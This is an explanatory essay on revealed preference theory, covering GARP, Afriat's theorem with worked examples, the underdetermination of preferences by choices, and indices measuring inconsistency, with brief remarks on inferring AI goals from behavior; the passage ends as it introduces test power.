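# What choices reveal about values: rationalizability, behavioral welfare economics and the underdetermination of preferences

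## What does it mean to say that choices reveal preferences?

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what people want from what they choose. The American economist Paul Samuelson started it in 1938, and most economists still judge policies in its spirit, counting what people would choose as the better outcome for them. Whether a tax or a pension rule looks good to economists therefore depends on what they think people want. The inference also matters to builders of AI systems, because many such systems learn their goals from human behavior and will pursue the wrong goals if they infer them incorrectly.

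A choice set is the set of options open to a person on some occasion, such as soup, salad and a sandwich. A choice function gives the option the person picks from each choice set. It describes only the person's behavior, not their motives. When ties can occur, so that a person would happily take either of two options, economists use the term choice correspondence instead.

A preference ordering is a ranking of the options, and nobody can observe it directly. It is complete, meaning that for any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other. It is also transitive, so someone who ranks soup at least as high as salad, and salad at least as high as the sandwich, ranks soup at least as high as the sandwich.

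A utility function assigns numbers to options so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. Utility is ordinal when only the order of the numbers matters. Any numbers that keep the order represent the same preferences, so soup 3, salad 2, sandwich 1 is equivalent to soup 1,000, salad 2, sandwich 1. Ordinal utility therefore cannot express that someone likes soup five hundred times as much as salad.

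### Samuelson's proposal

According to Wade Hands's *The Road to Rationalization*, the economists who built demand theory on utility in the 1870s, among them William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras, broadly thought of it as an amount of pleasure. Critics objected that nobody could measure this, and during the 1930s and 1940s economists fell back on ordinal rankings.

Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". His colleagues admitted that introspection could not tell them how utility behaves, but their theory still relied on the rate at which a person would give up a little of one good for a little of another. He saw no reason why introspection should be a better guide to that rate. He proposed starting with purchases instead and requiring only that they be consistent with one another.

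The consistency condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a person who chooses one option when a second is available will not, on another occasion, choose the second when the first is available. Suppose a shopper with $4 finds tea and coffee at $3 each and buys the tea, revealing a preference for tea over coffee. If she buys coffee the next day when tea still costs $3, she violates the axiom. If tea has gone up to $5, she does not, because she can no longer afford it and her purchase reveals nothing about how she ranks the two. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand 2019) describes the axiom as a test of the simplest form of the hypothesis that people maximize utility.

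Historians disagree about how radical Samuelson's proposal was. According to Hands, the original aim was to remove mental states such as preference and utility from the theory of consumer choice altogether. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, calls that picture of the young Samuelson misleading and argues that he advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. Samuelson's complaint about vestigial traces appeared in February of that year, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Whichever account is right, one can still treat a preference either as something in a person's head that causes her choices or as a summary of the choices themselves, and the mathematics looks the same either way.

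### Fit, uniqueness and welfare

"Her choices reveal her preferences" can mean that her choices fit some utility function, that they fit only one, or that the function they fit measures what is good for her. People often move from the weakest of these claims to the strongest without noticing, but each step needs its own argument.

Fit comes first. To rationalize a set of choices is to exhibit a preference or utility function under which every observed choice was a best available option. The word has nothing to do with making excuses. A model of choice is testable if some possible data would contradict it, and the claim that a person's choices fit some ranking is testable in this sense. (Terms vary: *Choice and Market Design* (2021) calls this property falsifiability, and keeps "testable" for theories with an effective procedure for checking the data.)

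Schenone (2023), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, restates a classic result. If we know what a person would choose from every possible subset of the options, a complete and transitive ranking explains her choices exactly when they satisfy the weak axiom. He also recalls an old example of a violation, in which a diner chooses chicken over steak tartare but switches to the steak tartare when frog legs are also on the menu. No single ranking of the three dishes produces both choices. The diner may still be sensible, because frog legs on the menu are a sign of a good kitchen, and raw beef is worth ordering only from a good kitchen. The violation therefore counts against a fixed ranking of the dishes as the menu lists them, but it doesn't show that the diner has no stable wants.

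Real data rarely cover every subset. For a finite list of purchases at known prices, the right condition is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a relative of the weak axiom. It rules out cycles of revealed preferences in which at least one preference is strict. A person who was indifferent between all options would count as choosing a best one whatever she did, so economists exclude this case by assuming that she would always prefer some slightly different bundle of goods.

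Choices that fit one ranking may also fit others. A quantity is identified when the data and the model's assumptions allow it only one value, and partially identified when they only narrow it to a set of values. If someone picks soup over salad and salad over a sandwich, her choices are consistent with a ranking. But if nobody has ever offered her pie, a ranking with pie at the top fits her choices as well as one with pie at the bottom. Assuming transitivity and setting ties aside, her ranking of the three dishes is identified, but the place of pie in it is not.

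*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) shows that asking more questions may not be enough to solve this problem. In its simplest case, a subject chooses between numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger. An experimenter offers him one pair of fractions after another, all strictly between 0 and 1, and after each answer picks a ranking that fits all his answers so far. If she had the infinite list of answers and assumed that his ranking has no sudden jumps, she could work out that he does not rank 0 above 1. But after any finite number of answers, some ranking without jumps still fits them all and puts 0 strictly above 1, because no question includes 0 or 1 and the ranking can change in the untested gaps next to them. The paper also shows that, whatever the subject's true preference, the experimenter may end up inferring that he is indifferent among all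 the alternatives.

Chambers and colleagues address this problem by also assuming that the subject prefers more to less along some scale that the experimenter can specify beforehand. Under suitable conditions of this kind, every ranking that fits the data approaches the true one. Utility functions are harder to pin down, because those that fit the data approach the true function only if they are carefully selected. The assumption also doesn't suit every case. For places at different schools, it would require every family to agree on which school is better, which Chambers and colleagues reject as unreasonable. Here, as elsewhere in the subject, identifying a single preference depends partly on the data and partly on the analyst's assumptions.

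Even if the data did single out one ranking, neither testability nor identification would settle whether the top-ranked option is good for the person, which is a question about welfare. In a 2016 article on behavioral welfare economics, the economist Douglas Bernheim sets out the premises that economists normally rely on to infer welfare from choice. They are that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, that coherent, stable preferences govern our judgments, and that those preferences guide our choices because we seek to benefit ourselves when we choose. Suppose a policy leads a woman named Norma to eat a salad rather than a sandwich. If the premises hold, we can tell whether she is better off just by finding out whether she would choose the salad.

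Bernheim accepts a qualified version of the premise about judgment but finds the one about coherent, stable preferences untenable. He thinks it more likely that people have no overall ranking. Instead, they have separate worries and pleasures, which they weigh against each other only when something forces them to, and the weights can shift with the circumstances. He still thinks choices are good evidence about welfare, but if he is right, an economist looking for a person's true ranking may be looking for something that does not exist.

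### Fruit or cake

A small example brings the difficulties together. A woman orders her lunch a week ahead and picks fruit for dessert. On the day, with fruit and cake in front of her, she picks the cake.

People sometimes choose one thing in advance and another when the time comes. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam, who did not know that they were in an experiment. Each employee chose a snack for the following week, either fruit or something unhealthy such as a chocolate bar or crisps. A week later the researchers returned with plenty of every snack and asked again, without mentioning the earlier choice. They divided the employees into four groups by whether each choice was made just after lunch or in the late afternoon, when people were hungry. Among those who had first chosen fruit, between 62% and 82% switched to an unhealthy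 snack, depending on the group. Among those who had first chosen an unhealthy snack, between 0% and 8% switched to fruit. The size of the effect depends on the setting, and a later Dutch study found much less switching. According to Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008), about half the participants planned on fruit, and a week later 27% switched to a candy bar or a waffle.

One reading is that the woman at lunch wants fruit and is weak-willed on the day. Read and van Leeuwen give numbers for a case like hers. Fruit is worth 25 to her at once and 200 later, and cake is worth 100 at once and 100 later, so fruit is worth more in total, 225 against 200. If she gives half weight to everything that is not immediate, then on the day fruit comes to 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and cake to 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, and she takes the cake. A week ahead nothing is immediate, so fruit comes to 0.5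 × 225 = 112.5 and cake to 0.5 × 200 = 100, and she orders the fruit.

But the larger total for fruit was an assumption. The same behavior would result if she wanted cake and her mistake were planning too austerely, rather than taking cake at Tuesday's lunch. If the later value of fruit is lowered to 160, cake is worth more in total, 200 against 185. If she also exaggerates later consequences by half when planning, then a week ahead fruit comes to 25 + 1.5 × 160 = 265 and cake to 100 + 1.5 × 100 = 250, so she orders fruit. On the day, she weighs everything correctly and takes cake.

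The Amsterdam data give this reading some support. Among employees who would be hungry when the snack arrived, 44% of those who chose just after lunch picked fruit in advance, compared with 22% of those who were hungry when they chose. But a difference in hunger cannot fully explain the results, because people who were equally hungry on both occasions also shifted toward junk food. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette, who know how strong the desire is but demand a restraint from their future selves that they will not show now. That demand may be wise or needlessly severe, and we cannot tell which from the snacks they took.

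She may also have made no mistake and want different things at different times, fruit when she thinks about next week and cake when she is about to eat. On this reading she does not violate the weak axiom, because fruit chosen a week ahead and fruit chosen on the spot count as different options. The half weight on later consequences, which looked like weakness of will, then just describes her tastes at lunchtime.

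All three readings fit both choices perfectly. When rival accounts of a person's values fit the same behavior equally well, the behavior underdetermines those values. More observations of the same kind may not help. Suppose she asks the kitchen to refuse any swap on the day. A weak-willed person who knew her weakness would ask for that, but so would an austere planner, or someone whose wants change and who currently wants next week's dessert to be fruit. More generally, behavior alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its way of pursuing them, a result known in machine learning research as the planner–reward theorem.

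Now suppose that she is away, and a colleague has to fill in next week's order for her, with no changes allowed on the day. If she wants fruit but is weak-willed, the colleague should order fruit, and the ban on changes helps her. If she wants cake but plans too austerely, the colleague should order cake, even though she has never ordered it in advance. If she wants different things at different times, the colleague has to decide whether to follow her wish when planning or her wish when eating. Her choices express both wishes, so the colleague can't use them to rank one above the other.

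## When can a set of choices be explained by some utility function?

If we place no restriction on the utility function, we can explain any set of choices, because a function that gives every option the same number fits them all. Ruling out that function would not help much, because other trivial functions remain. *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior* (Reny, 2014) mentions one that assigns 1 to every bundle of goods the person has ever chosen and 0 to all the rest. The hypothesis that people maximize utility becomes testable only when we add an assumption about what they want.

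For purchases, economists usually assume that more is better. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on one bundle when another would have cost $8. She must strictly prefer the one she bought, because otherwise she would have done better to buy the cheaper bundle and spend the other $2 on more goods. The same conclusion follows from the weaker assumption that, for any bundle, she would prefer some slightly different one, because a bundle slightly better than the $8 one would also have been within her budget.

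### Revealed preferences and cycles

At prices p, a bundle of goods x costs p·x, the sum of each good's price times its quantity. A shopper who buys x at prices p reveals a preference for x over y if y would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x). She reveals a strict preference if y would have cost less (p·y < p·x). If more is better, any utility function U that rationalizes her purchases must have U(x) ≥ U(y) for a revealed preference and U(x) > U(y) for a strict one.

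A utility maximizer must obey GARP, the ban on cycles that contain a strict preference. If she revealed a preference for x over y, for y over z, and strictly for z over x, then U(x) ≥ U(y) ≥ U(z) > U(x), which would make U(x) greater than itself.

The axiom has to cover long cycles because checking only short ones can miss an inconsistency. Suppose a shopper buys a pound of apples when apples cost $2, bananas $1 and cherries $3. Later she buys a pound of bananas when bananas cost $2, cherries $1 and apples $3, and then a pound of cherries when cherries cost $2, apples $1 and bananas $3. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they rank apples above bananas, bananas above cherries and cherries above apples. This cannot happen with only two goods, where checking the purchases pair by pair is enough, according to *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier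 and Quah, 2024).

### Afriat's theorem

That utility maximizers satisfy GARP is obvious. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the converse holds too, which is surprising. Given a finite list of purchases, with bundle xₜ bought at prices pₜ on occasion t, the following four conditions are equivalent:

1. Some preference ordering rationalizes the purchases, and under it the shopper would always prefer some slightly different bundle.
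2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

The inequalities for uₜ and λₜ are called the Afriat inequalities. We can read uₜ as the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λₜ as the utility of an extra dollar to the shopper then. The bracket is how many more dollars the other bundle would have cost. So the other bundle's utility can exceed that of xₜ by at most λₜ for each extra dollar. Concave utility functions have this property. Concavity means roughly that each further unit adds no more utility than the one before.

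Much of the proof is short. A function of the kind in the last condition gives a preference ordering of the kind in the first, and the argument about cycles takes us from there to GARP. To get from the Afriat inequalities to a utility function, Afriat simply wrote one down:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ)

Each expression in this list is a linear function of x that rises with the quantity of every good, so their minimum, U, is continuous and concave and also rises with every good. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, check in two steps that U rationalizes the data. First, at the bundle xₜ, the expression for occasion t equals uₜ, and the inequalities make every other expression at least as large, so U(xₜ) = uₜ. Second, any other bundle the shopper could have afforded on occasion t costs no more than xₜ, so the expression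 for occasion t is at most uₜ at that bundle, and U, being the minimum, cannot be higher.

The hard part is finding the numbers when we know only that GARP holds. Fostel and colleagues start with the case in which, at the prices of each purchase, no other bundle on the list costs exactly as much as the one bought. There must then be some purchase at whose prices every other bundle cost more. Otherwise we could go from any purchase to a cheaper bundle that the shopper passed over, then repeat the step from the purchase of that bundle. Because the list is finite, we would eventually return to a purchase we had already visited and complete a cycle that GARP forbids.

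We can set that purchase aside, find numbers for the others, and then bring it back with a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities at the other purchases' prices. Because every other bundle cost more at the returning purchase's prices, we can make its multiplier large enough to satisfy the remaining inequalities. Starting from one purchase and adding the rest in this way produces numbers for the whole list. Exact ties in cost can make the choice of multiplier fail, because multiplying a difference of zero still gives zero. Afriat's original argument was correct only without ties, and later writers, including Fostel and colleagues, proved the general case.

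A computer can run the test quickly. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test purchases for consistency, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. His test lists the direct revealed preferences, extends them through chains, and looks for a chain whose last bundle is strictly preferred to its first. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of purchases.

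### A consistent shopper

On Monday rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2. A shopper buys 6 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. By Friday the prices have swapped, and she buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans. The two bundles cost:

| | 6 kg rice, 2 kg beans | 2 kg rice, 4 kg beans |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: prices (1, 2) | $10 (bought) | $10 |
| Friday: prices (2, 1) | $14 | $8 (bought) |

On Monday she spent $10 and could have bought Friday's bundle for the same amount, so she reveals a weak preference for Monday's bundle. On Friday she spent only $8 and Monday's bundle would have cost $14, so that choice doesn't show how she ranks the two. There is no cycle, so GARP holds.

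With u₁ and λ₁ for Monday and u₂ and λ₂ for Friday, the Afriat inequalities are

u₂ ≤ u₁ + 0 × λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 6 × λ₂.

We can follow the recipe from the proof. Friday is the purchase to set aside, because Monday's bundle cost more at Friday's prices. Start with u₁ = 10 and λ₁ = 1. Friday's utility can be at most 10, so let u₂ = 8. Then 6λ₂ must be at least 2, and λ₂ = 1 is large enough. For r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans, the utility function is

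U(r, b) = min{10 + (r + 2b − 10), 8 + (2r + b − 8)} = min{r + 2b, 2r + b}.

A bundle's utility is the lower of its cost at Monday's prices and its cost at Friday's prices. Monday's bundle has a utility of 10 and Friday's has a utility of 8. No bundle within Monday's $10 budget can have a utility above 10, and none within Friday's $8 budget can have a utility above 8, so both purchases were the best available.

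Other numbers work too. Let u₁ = u₂ = 8 and keep both multipliers at 1. The inequalities become 8 ≤ 8 and 8 ≤ 14, and the utility function is

V(r, b) = min{r + 2b − 2, 2r + b}.

Under V, both bundles score 8, so she likes them equally. V explains her purchases as well as U does, but the two functions also rank bundles she never bought differently. Three kilos of each food scores 9 under U, which is better than Friday's bundle, but 7 under V, which is worse. Because utility is ordinal here, her purchases can't fix the size of the numbers, and they don't fully determine the order either.

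### An inconsistent shopper

Another shopper faces the same prices. On Monday he buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans, and on Friday he buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. He spends $10 each time, but on each day the other day's bundle would have cost $8. He therefore reveals a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which violates GARP.

The Afriat inequalities show the same failure. They require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

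This verdict assumes that more is better and that the shopper can spend what he saves. Dziewulski and colleagues give a case where he can't. A person buys one unit of a good for $3 when a unit of another costs $2, and buys the other when the prices swap. If both goods come only in whole units, the dollar he could have saved each time would have bought nothing, so his choices are consistent with caring only about the number of units. In the rice and beans example, the $2 the shopper could have saved on Monday would have bought two more kilos of rice, even if both foods were sold only in whole kilos. He therefore gave up a bundle that was better than Friday's under any increasing utility function.

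The violation doesn't show why his choices were inconsistent. His tastes may have changed between Monday and Friday, or he may have shopped carelessly. He may also have taken price as a sign of quality, which would explain why he bought more of whichever food was more expensive each day. The violation also doesn't show how serious the inconsistency is, which economists measure with separate indices.

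### What a finite list of purchases leaves open

Afriat's theorem shows that if any non-satiated preference ordering fits a finite list of purchases, so does a concave utility function. A concave function implies a taste for mixtures, meaning that if two bundles are equally good, half of each is at least as good. Many people presumably lack this taste for some goods, but ordinary purchases can never prove that they lack it.

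The reason is that when unit prices are fixed, the cost of a mixture of two bundles lies between the costs of the bundles. To refute a taste for mixtures, we would have to see someone turn down a cheaper mixture for something she likes no better than either bundle. But if the mixture was cheaper than what she bought, so was at least one of the bundles, and her choice would already violate GARP. Under a tariff that charges more per unit as consumption grows, she may be able to afford the mixture but neither bundle. Her choices can then contradict concavity without violating GARP. Bulk discounts do not create this possibility.

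The numbers in the constructed utility function can also be arbitrary. Fostel and colleagues point out that if each bundle was cheaper than all the others on the occasion it was bought, we can choose the numbers to put the bundles in any order. Such purchases pass the test because the shopper has revealed no preference between any two of the bundles she bought.

We can recover a set of preferences that fit the choices. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe the method in terms of indifference curves, which join bundles that a person likes equally. The data place an inner and an outer bound on each curve. For example, the consistent shopper could have bought 3 kilos of each food for $9 on Monday, but she spent $10 on 6 kilos of rice and 2 of beans, so she strictly prefers the bundle she bought. The curve through the 3-and-3 bundle must therefore pass below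 Monday's bundle, but it can pass above or below Friday's, as U and V show. With few purchases the bounds may be far apart, and Crawford and De Rock acknowledge the complaint that the approach then does little to narrow down preferences.

Forecasts are ranges for the same reason. Suppose both foods now cost $1 a kilo and our consistent shopper has $7 to spend. She could buy Friday's bundle for $6, so she must strictly prefer whatever she buys to that bundle. If she bought at most 1 kilo of rice and spent the rest on beans, her new bundle would have cost at most $8 at Friday's prices. She could have afforded it then, so it can't be better than the bundle she chose. If her tastes are stable, she will therefore buy more than 1 kilo of rice, but we can't tell from her two earlier purchases how much more.

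Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies this method to machines. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a system's goals from its behavior. His example is an enemy radar that adapts to the movements of a drone. He treats the drone's movements as prices and the radar's responses as purchases, then uses the Afriat inequalities to test whether the radar is maximizing a utility function. Krishnamurthy argues that because many utility functions fit the radar's behavior, a single best estimate is not useful, so he estimates a set of them.

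### When more data settle the matter

Observing more purchases narrows the set of preferences that fit, but reduces it to one only under further conditions. Even a complete demand function, which gives the bundle a person would buy at every combination of prices and income, may fit more than one preference ordering. As Chambers and colleagues recount, *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior* (Mas-Colell, 1977) illustrates this with an example due to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley.

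Mas-Colell also found conditions that rule such cases out. The main one is that a small change in income changes what a person buys by no more than some fixed multiple of that change. In 1978 he extended the result to growing lists of purchases. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) explains that if demand satisfies this condition and another on its behavior at the boundary, and if the observed budgets become rich enough, then any sequence of preference orderings that fit the growing list approaches the true ordering.

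Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, assume that preferences are smooth and that a person's purchases eventually come close to every possible bundle. Any fixed number of purchases still leaves some pair of bundles unranked. But for any given pair, a finite number of purchases will reveal which bundle she prefers, unless she is indifferent between them. In the earlier example with numbers between 0 and 1, no finite number of answers settled how the subject ranked 0 and 1. The difference is that a purchase compares the chosen bundle with everything else in the budget, whereas each of those questions compared only two numbers.

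Kübler and colleagues say their results can't be applied directly in empirical work. We cannot say in advance how many purchases a given pair will need, and real shoppers don't face an endless variety of prices while their tastes stay the same. The results matter because they show that identification is possible in principle. If it weren't, there would be little point in looking for better data.

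Afriat's theorem covers only finite lists of purchases. Reny proved that an increasing utility function fits any set of purchases, finite or infinite, exactly when the set satisfies GARP. Since a violation of GARP is always a finite cycle, a finite number of choices would be enough to show that a person's demand is inconsistent with maximizing utility, if it is.

However, an infinite set of choices can satisfy GARP without fitting any concave utility function. Reny's example is the utility function b + √(a + b²), where a and b are quantities of two goods. Its indifference curves are straight lines that are not parallel. If we record the prices at which each possible bundle is an optimal choice, the data satisfy GARP, but no concave utility function fits them all.

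### What counts as the same option?

So far we have assumed that a kilo of rice on Monday is the same thing as a kilo of rice on Friday. Every test of consistency needs an assumption like this, because two choices can conflict only if they involve the same options.

The economist Amartya Sen gave well-known examples in which the assumption fails. A dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit basket politely takes nothing, but she would have taken an apple if there had been two. She chooses taking nothing over taking an apple in the first case and does the reverse in the second. This violates the weak axiom, but her behavior is not odd. In another example, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He would have learned something about his host from the menu, much as the diner learned about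 the kitchen from the frog legs. The dinner guest learns nothing new about apples, and declines only because taking the last one would be rude.

The obvious repair is to redescribe the options. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, so a polite guest can rank them differently. But if we allow redescription without limit, every possible pattern of choices fits some preference ordering. Suppose we describe each option by listing everything else on the menu, so that no option appears on more than one menu. A revealed preference holds only between options on the same menu, so a cycle would have to lie within a single menu. To complete it, the person would have to both choose and reject the same option on one occasion, which is impossible. The economist Marcel Richter proved that choices without such cycles always fit some preference ordering, whatever kind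 of options they involve.

If the description of a bundle includes the prices at which the shopper buys it, one utility function can rationalize the choices of every shopper who spends all her money, even if we assume that more is better. We can define a bundle's utility as the amount of money it costs at those prices. This utility rises with the quantity of every good, and at any given prices, no bundle within the budget has higher utility than one that uses up the budget. The function therefore rationalizes even the choices of the man who bought more of whichever food was more expensive.

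If we describe options so fully that none appears on two menus, choices also can't reveal how a person ranks options from different menus. For example, nobody can offer the guest a choice between taking the last apple and taking one of two apples, because the basket can't hold exactly one apple and exactly two at the same time.

Consistency is a stricter requirement when we describe options more coarsely. Dziewulski and colleagues discuss a case that we can picture as a bet on a fair coin. A ticket that pays $10 on heads costs $2, and one that pays $10 on tails costs $1. Someone buys one heads ticket. For the same money, she could have bought two tails tickets and had the same chance of winning twice as much. Her choice satisfies GARP because a single purchase cannot form a cycle, and she may simply value money more when the coin lands heads. But if we assume that $10 on heads is the same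 to her as $10 on tails, this one purchase is inconsistent with preferring more money.

One sensible limit on how finely we describe the options is that a redescription should make new predictions. If the guest avoids the last apple out of politeness, she should also leave the last pear, and she should take the apple if the host mentions another bowl in the kitchen. We could check these predictions and find them false. Describing every option by its entire menu makes no such predictions.

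But a distinction can help us predict choices accurately without being a good one. If a diner always orders fish from blue menus and meat from white ones, we could predict her orders perfectly by counting "fish from a blue menu" as a separate dish. Most of us would still think that the color of the menu doesn't make it a different dish.

The philosopher John Broome proposed a stricter rule, which treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is a man named Maurice. Offered Rome or the mountains, Maurice chooses Rome because mountains frighten him. Offered Rome or staying at home, he stays at home because sightseeing bores him. But offered the mountains or staying at home, he chooses the mountains because he thinks refusing would be cowardly. His choices form a cycle unless "staying at home after turning down the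 mountains" is a different option from "staying at home when the alternative was Rome". On Broome's rule, Maurice is consistent if it is reasonable to care about cowardice in this way, and the diner with the colored menus is consistent only if she has some reason to care about the color.

We can't tell from Maurice's choices whether his reason is a good one. We have to judge that ourselves, just as an evaluator has to judge whether a default is part of an option or only an ancillary condition. Many economists would rather avoid such judgments and say that people may want whatever they like so long as they are consistent. Broome replies that consistency then requires nothing of anyone. If it can be reasonable to care about any difference at all, the blue-menu diner has as good a defense as Maurice, and so does anyone else whose choices seem to form a cycle.

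## How far do real choices depart from consistency, and could the tests tell?

A set of purchases either satisfies GARP or violates it. A shopper who wastes a cent can fail the test, and so can one who wastes half his income, so economists have developed indices of how serious a violation is. They also have to ask how informative a pass is, because with some combinations of prices and budgets a shopper has almost no chance of violating GARP.

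### Measuring an inconsistency

We can calculate the main indices for the inconsistent shopper, who spent $10 each day but could have bought the other day's bundle for $8.

To find Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, we weaken the definition of revealed preference. For a number e between 0 and 1, we say that buying x at prices p reveals a preference only over bundles that would have cost no more than e times p·x. The index is the highest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. If e is 0.9, we treat the shopper's $10 as $9. That is more than $8, so his purchases still imply that he strictly prefers each bundle to the other. If e is 0.8, we treat his $10 as $8 and neither preference is strict, so his index is 0.8.

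This means that some utility function fits his purchases if we let him waste up to 20% of his money each time, but not if we allow less. If he likes Friday's bundle at least as much as Monday's, he could have done at least as well on Monday for $8. If he prefers Monday's bundle, he could have done better on Friday for $8. Either way, he wasted at least $2 on one of the two days.

Economists disagree about whether the index should be read as a measure of waste. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends this reading, in which the shopper tries to reach some level of utility cheaply and doesn't quite succeed. It also mentions a more psychological reading, in which he can't tell similar bundles apart.

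Varian's version allows a different e for each purchase and looks for the set of values closest to 1 that makes the choices consistent. For our shopper, we can leave one day at 1 and lower the other to just under 0.8. The average shortfall is then about 0.1, half of what Afriat's index gives, because we lower e for only one purchase. We still can't tell which day's purchase was the mistake, since lowering either value works equally well. In larger datasets, the answer can also depend on how we measure closeness.

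The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of a person's purchases that together satisfy GARP, and so can be explained by a single utility function. Our shopper made two purchases, and we have to drop one, so his index is one half. The index ignores the amounts of money involved, so he would get the same score if he had wasted one cent each day instead of $2.

In 2011 Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed measuring a violation by how much money a trader could extract from it. The trader buys Monday's bundle at Friday's prices for $8 and sells it to our shopper at Monday's prices for $10. He also buys Friday's bundle at Monday's prices for $8 and sells it at Friday's prices for $10. He makes $4 from a shopper who spends $20, so the money pump index is 4/20 = 0.2. For a cycle of n purchases, the index is

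[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + … + pₙ·xₙ).

Echenique and colleagues use the trader only to measure the inconsistency in money. They take no position on whether real traders exploit people this way.

For our shopper, Afriat's index and the money pump index both point to 20%, but they can differ widely. In an example from Echenique and colleagues, scaled here to round numbers, a shopper makes three purchases, for $10, $10 and $100. The second bundle would have cost exactly $10 when she bought the first, and the third would have cost exactly $10 when she bought the second. But when she bought the third for $100, the first would have cost only $1. The trader could make $99 from her $120 of spending, so the money pump index is 0.825. Afriat's index is 1, the score of a perfectly consistent shopper, because lowering e by any amount removes the two ties and breaks the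 cycle.

Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the money pump index can jump when a person's choices change only slightly, whereas Afriat's index changes smoothly. The money pump index is also hard to compute as an average over all cycles, since 26 purchases allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ of them. According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand, finding just the best or worst cycle is much faster.

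### Violations that may be noise

Some violations may come from errors in the data. For example, a supermarket's records may show the shelf price when the shopper paid a different price at the till. Before treating an index as low as 0.8 as evidence of inconsistent choices, we need to know whether errors of a plausible size could have produced it.

Echenique and colleagues derive a test from the money pump. For two purchases, the trader's profit is (p₁ − p₂)·(x₁ − x₂). Suppose that each recorded price is the true price plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The profit is then the sum of a part due to the true prices and a part due to the errors. If the shopper was rational at the true prices, and an extra dollar was worth as much to him on both days, the Afriat inequalities imply that the first part is zero or negative, so the second must be at least as large as the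 observed profit.

Our shopper's two bundles differ by 2 kilos of each food, so the standard deviation of the error part is 4σ. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations only 5% of the time. We can therefore reject rationality at the 5% level if the $4 profit is more than 1.645 × 4σ, which holds when σ is less than about 61 cents. Since the true prices are supposed to be around $1 and $2, errors as large as 61 cents would be remarkable, so recording errors are unlikely to explain this shopper's inconsistency.

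We usually don't know σ, so it helps to work out how large the errors would have to be. For a similar test of errors in quantities, Varian suggested finding the smallest changes to the recorded quantities that would make the data satisfy GARP, then asking whether errors of that size were believable. A later test, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand also describe, finds the smallest amount of slack that makes the Afriat inequalities solvable, which is $2 for our shopper. The researcher then simulates measurement errors to see whether they could explain that much slack. This test is easier to compute than Varian's but rejects rationality less readily.

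Echenique and colleagues applied the money pump to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern city, recorded by checkout scanners from June 1991 to June 1993. Scanner data cover the same household through many price changes, whereas many earlier studies had to match similar households from different surveys. GARP was violated at least once by 396 of the households, but the typical money pump index was only about 6%, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. Violations were more severe among smaller, older, poorer and less educated households. They were no worse in comparisons between peak and off-peak periods, so seasonal tastes did not seem to be the cause.

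Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational and the prices contained errors. This is only limited support for rationality because, as they acknowledge, the test rejects rationality too rarely. It compares the trader's profit with an upper limit on what errors could produce. We can fairly conclude that most of these households were only mildly inconsistent, but not that they were fully consistent once price errors are accounted for.

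### When random choices would pass

Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on Monday, when rice costs $1 and beans cost $2, and $30 on Friday, when the prices have swapped. If she spends all her money, whatever she buys on Friday would have cost at least $15 on Monday. She could not have afforded it then, so Monday's purchase can't reveal a preference for Monday's bundle over Friday's. No cycle is possible, and she will satisfy GARP even if she chooses at random. Data in which total spending varies a lot and prices vary little tend to have this problem, which makes inconsistent choices hard to detect.

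The power of a test is the probability that it detects irrational behavior. Calculating it requires specifying what irrational behavior looks like, which could be many things. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed a benchmark that most researchers still use: a person who spends the whole budget but picks a point on each budget line at random, with every point equally likely. The power of the test is then the probability that this person violates GARP.

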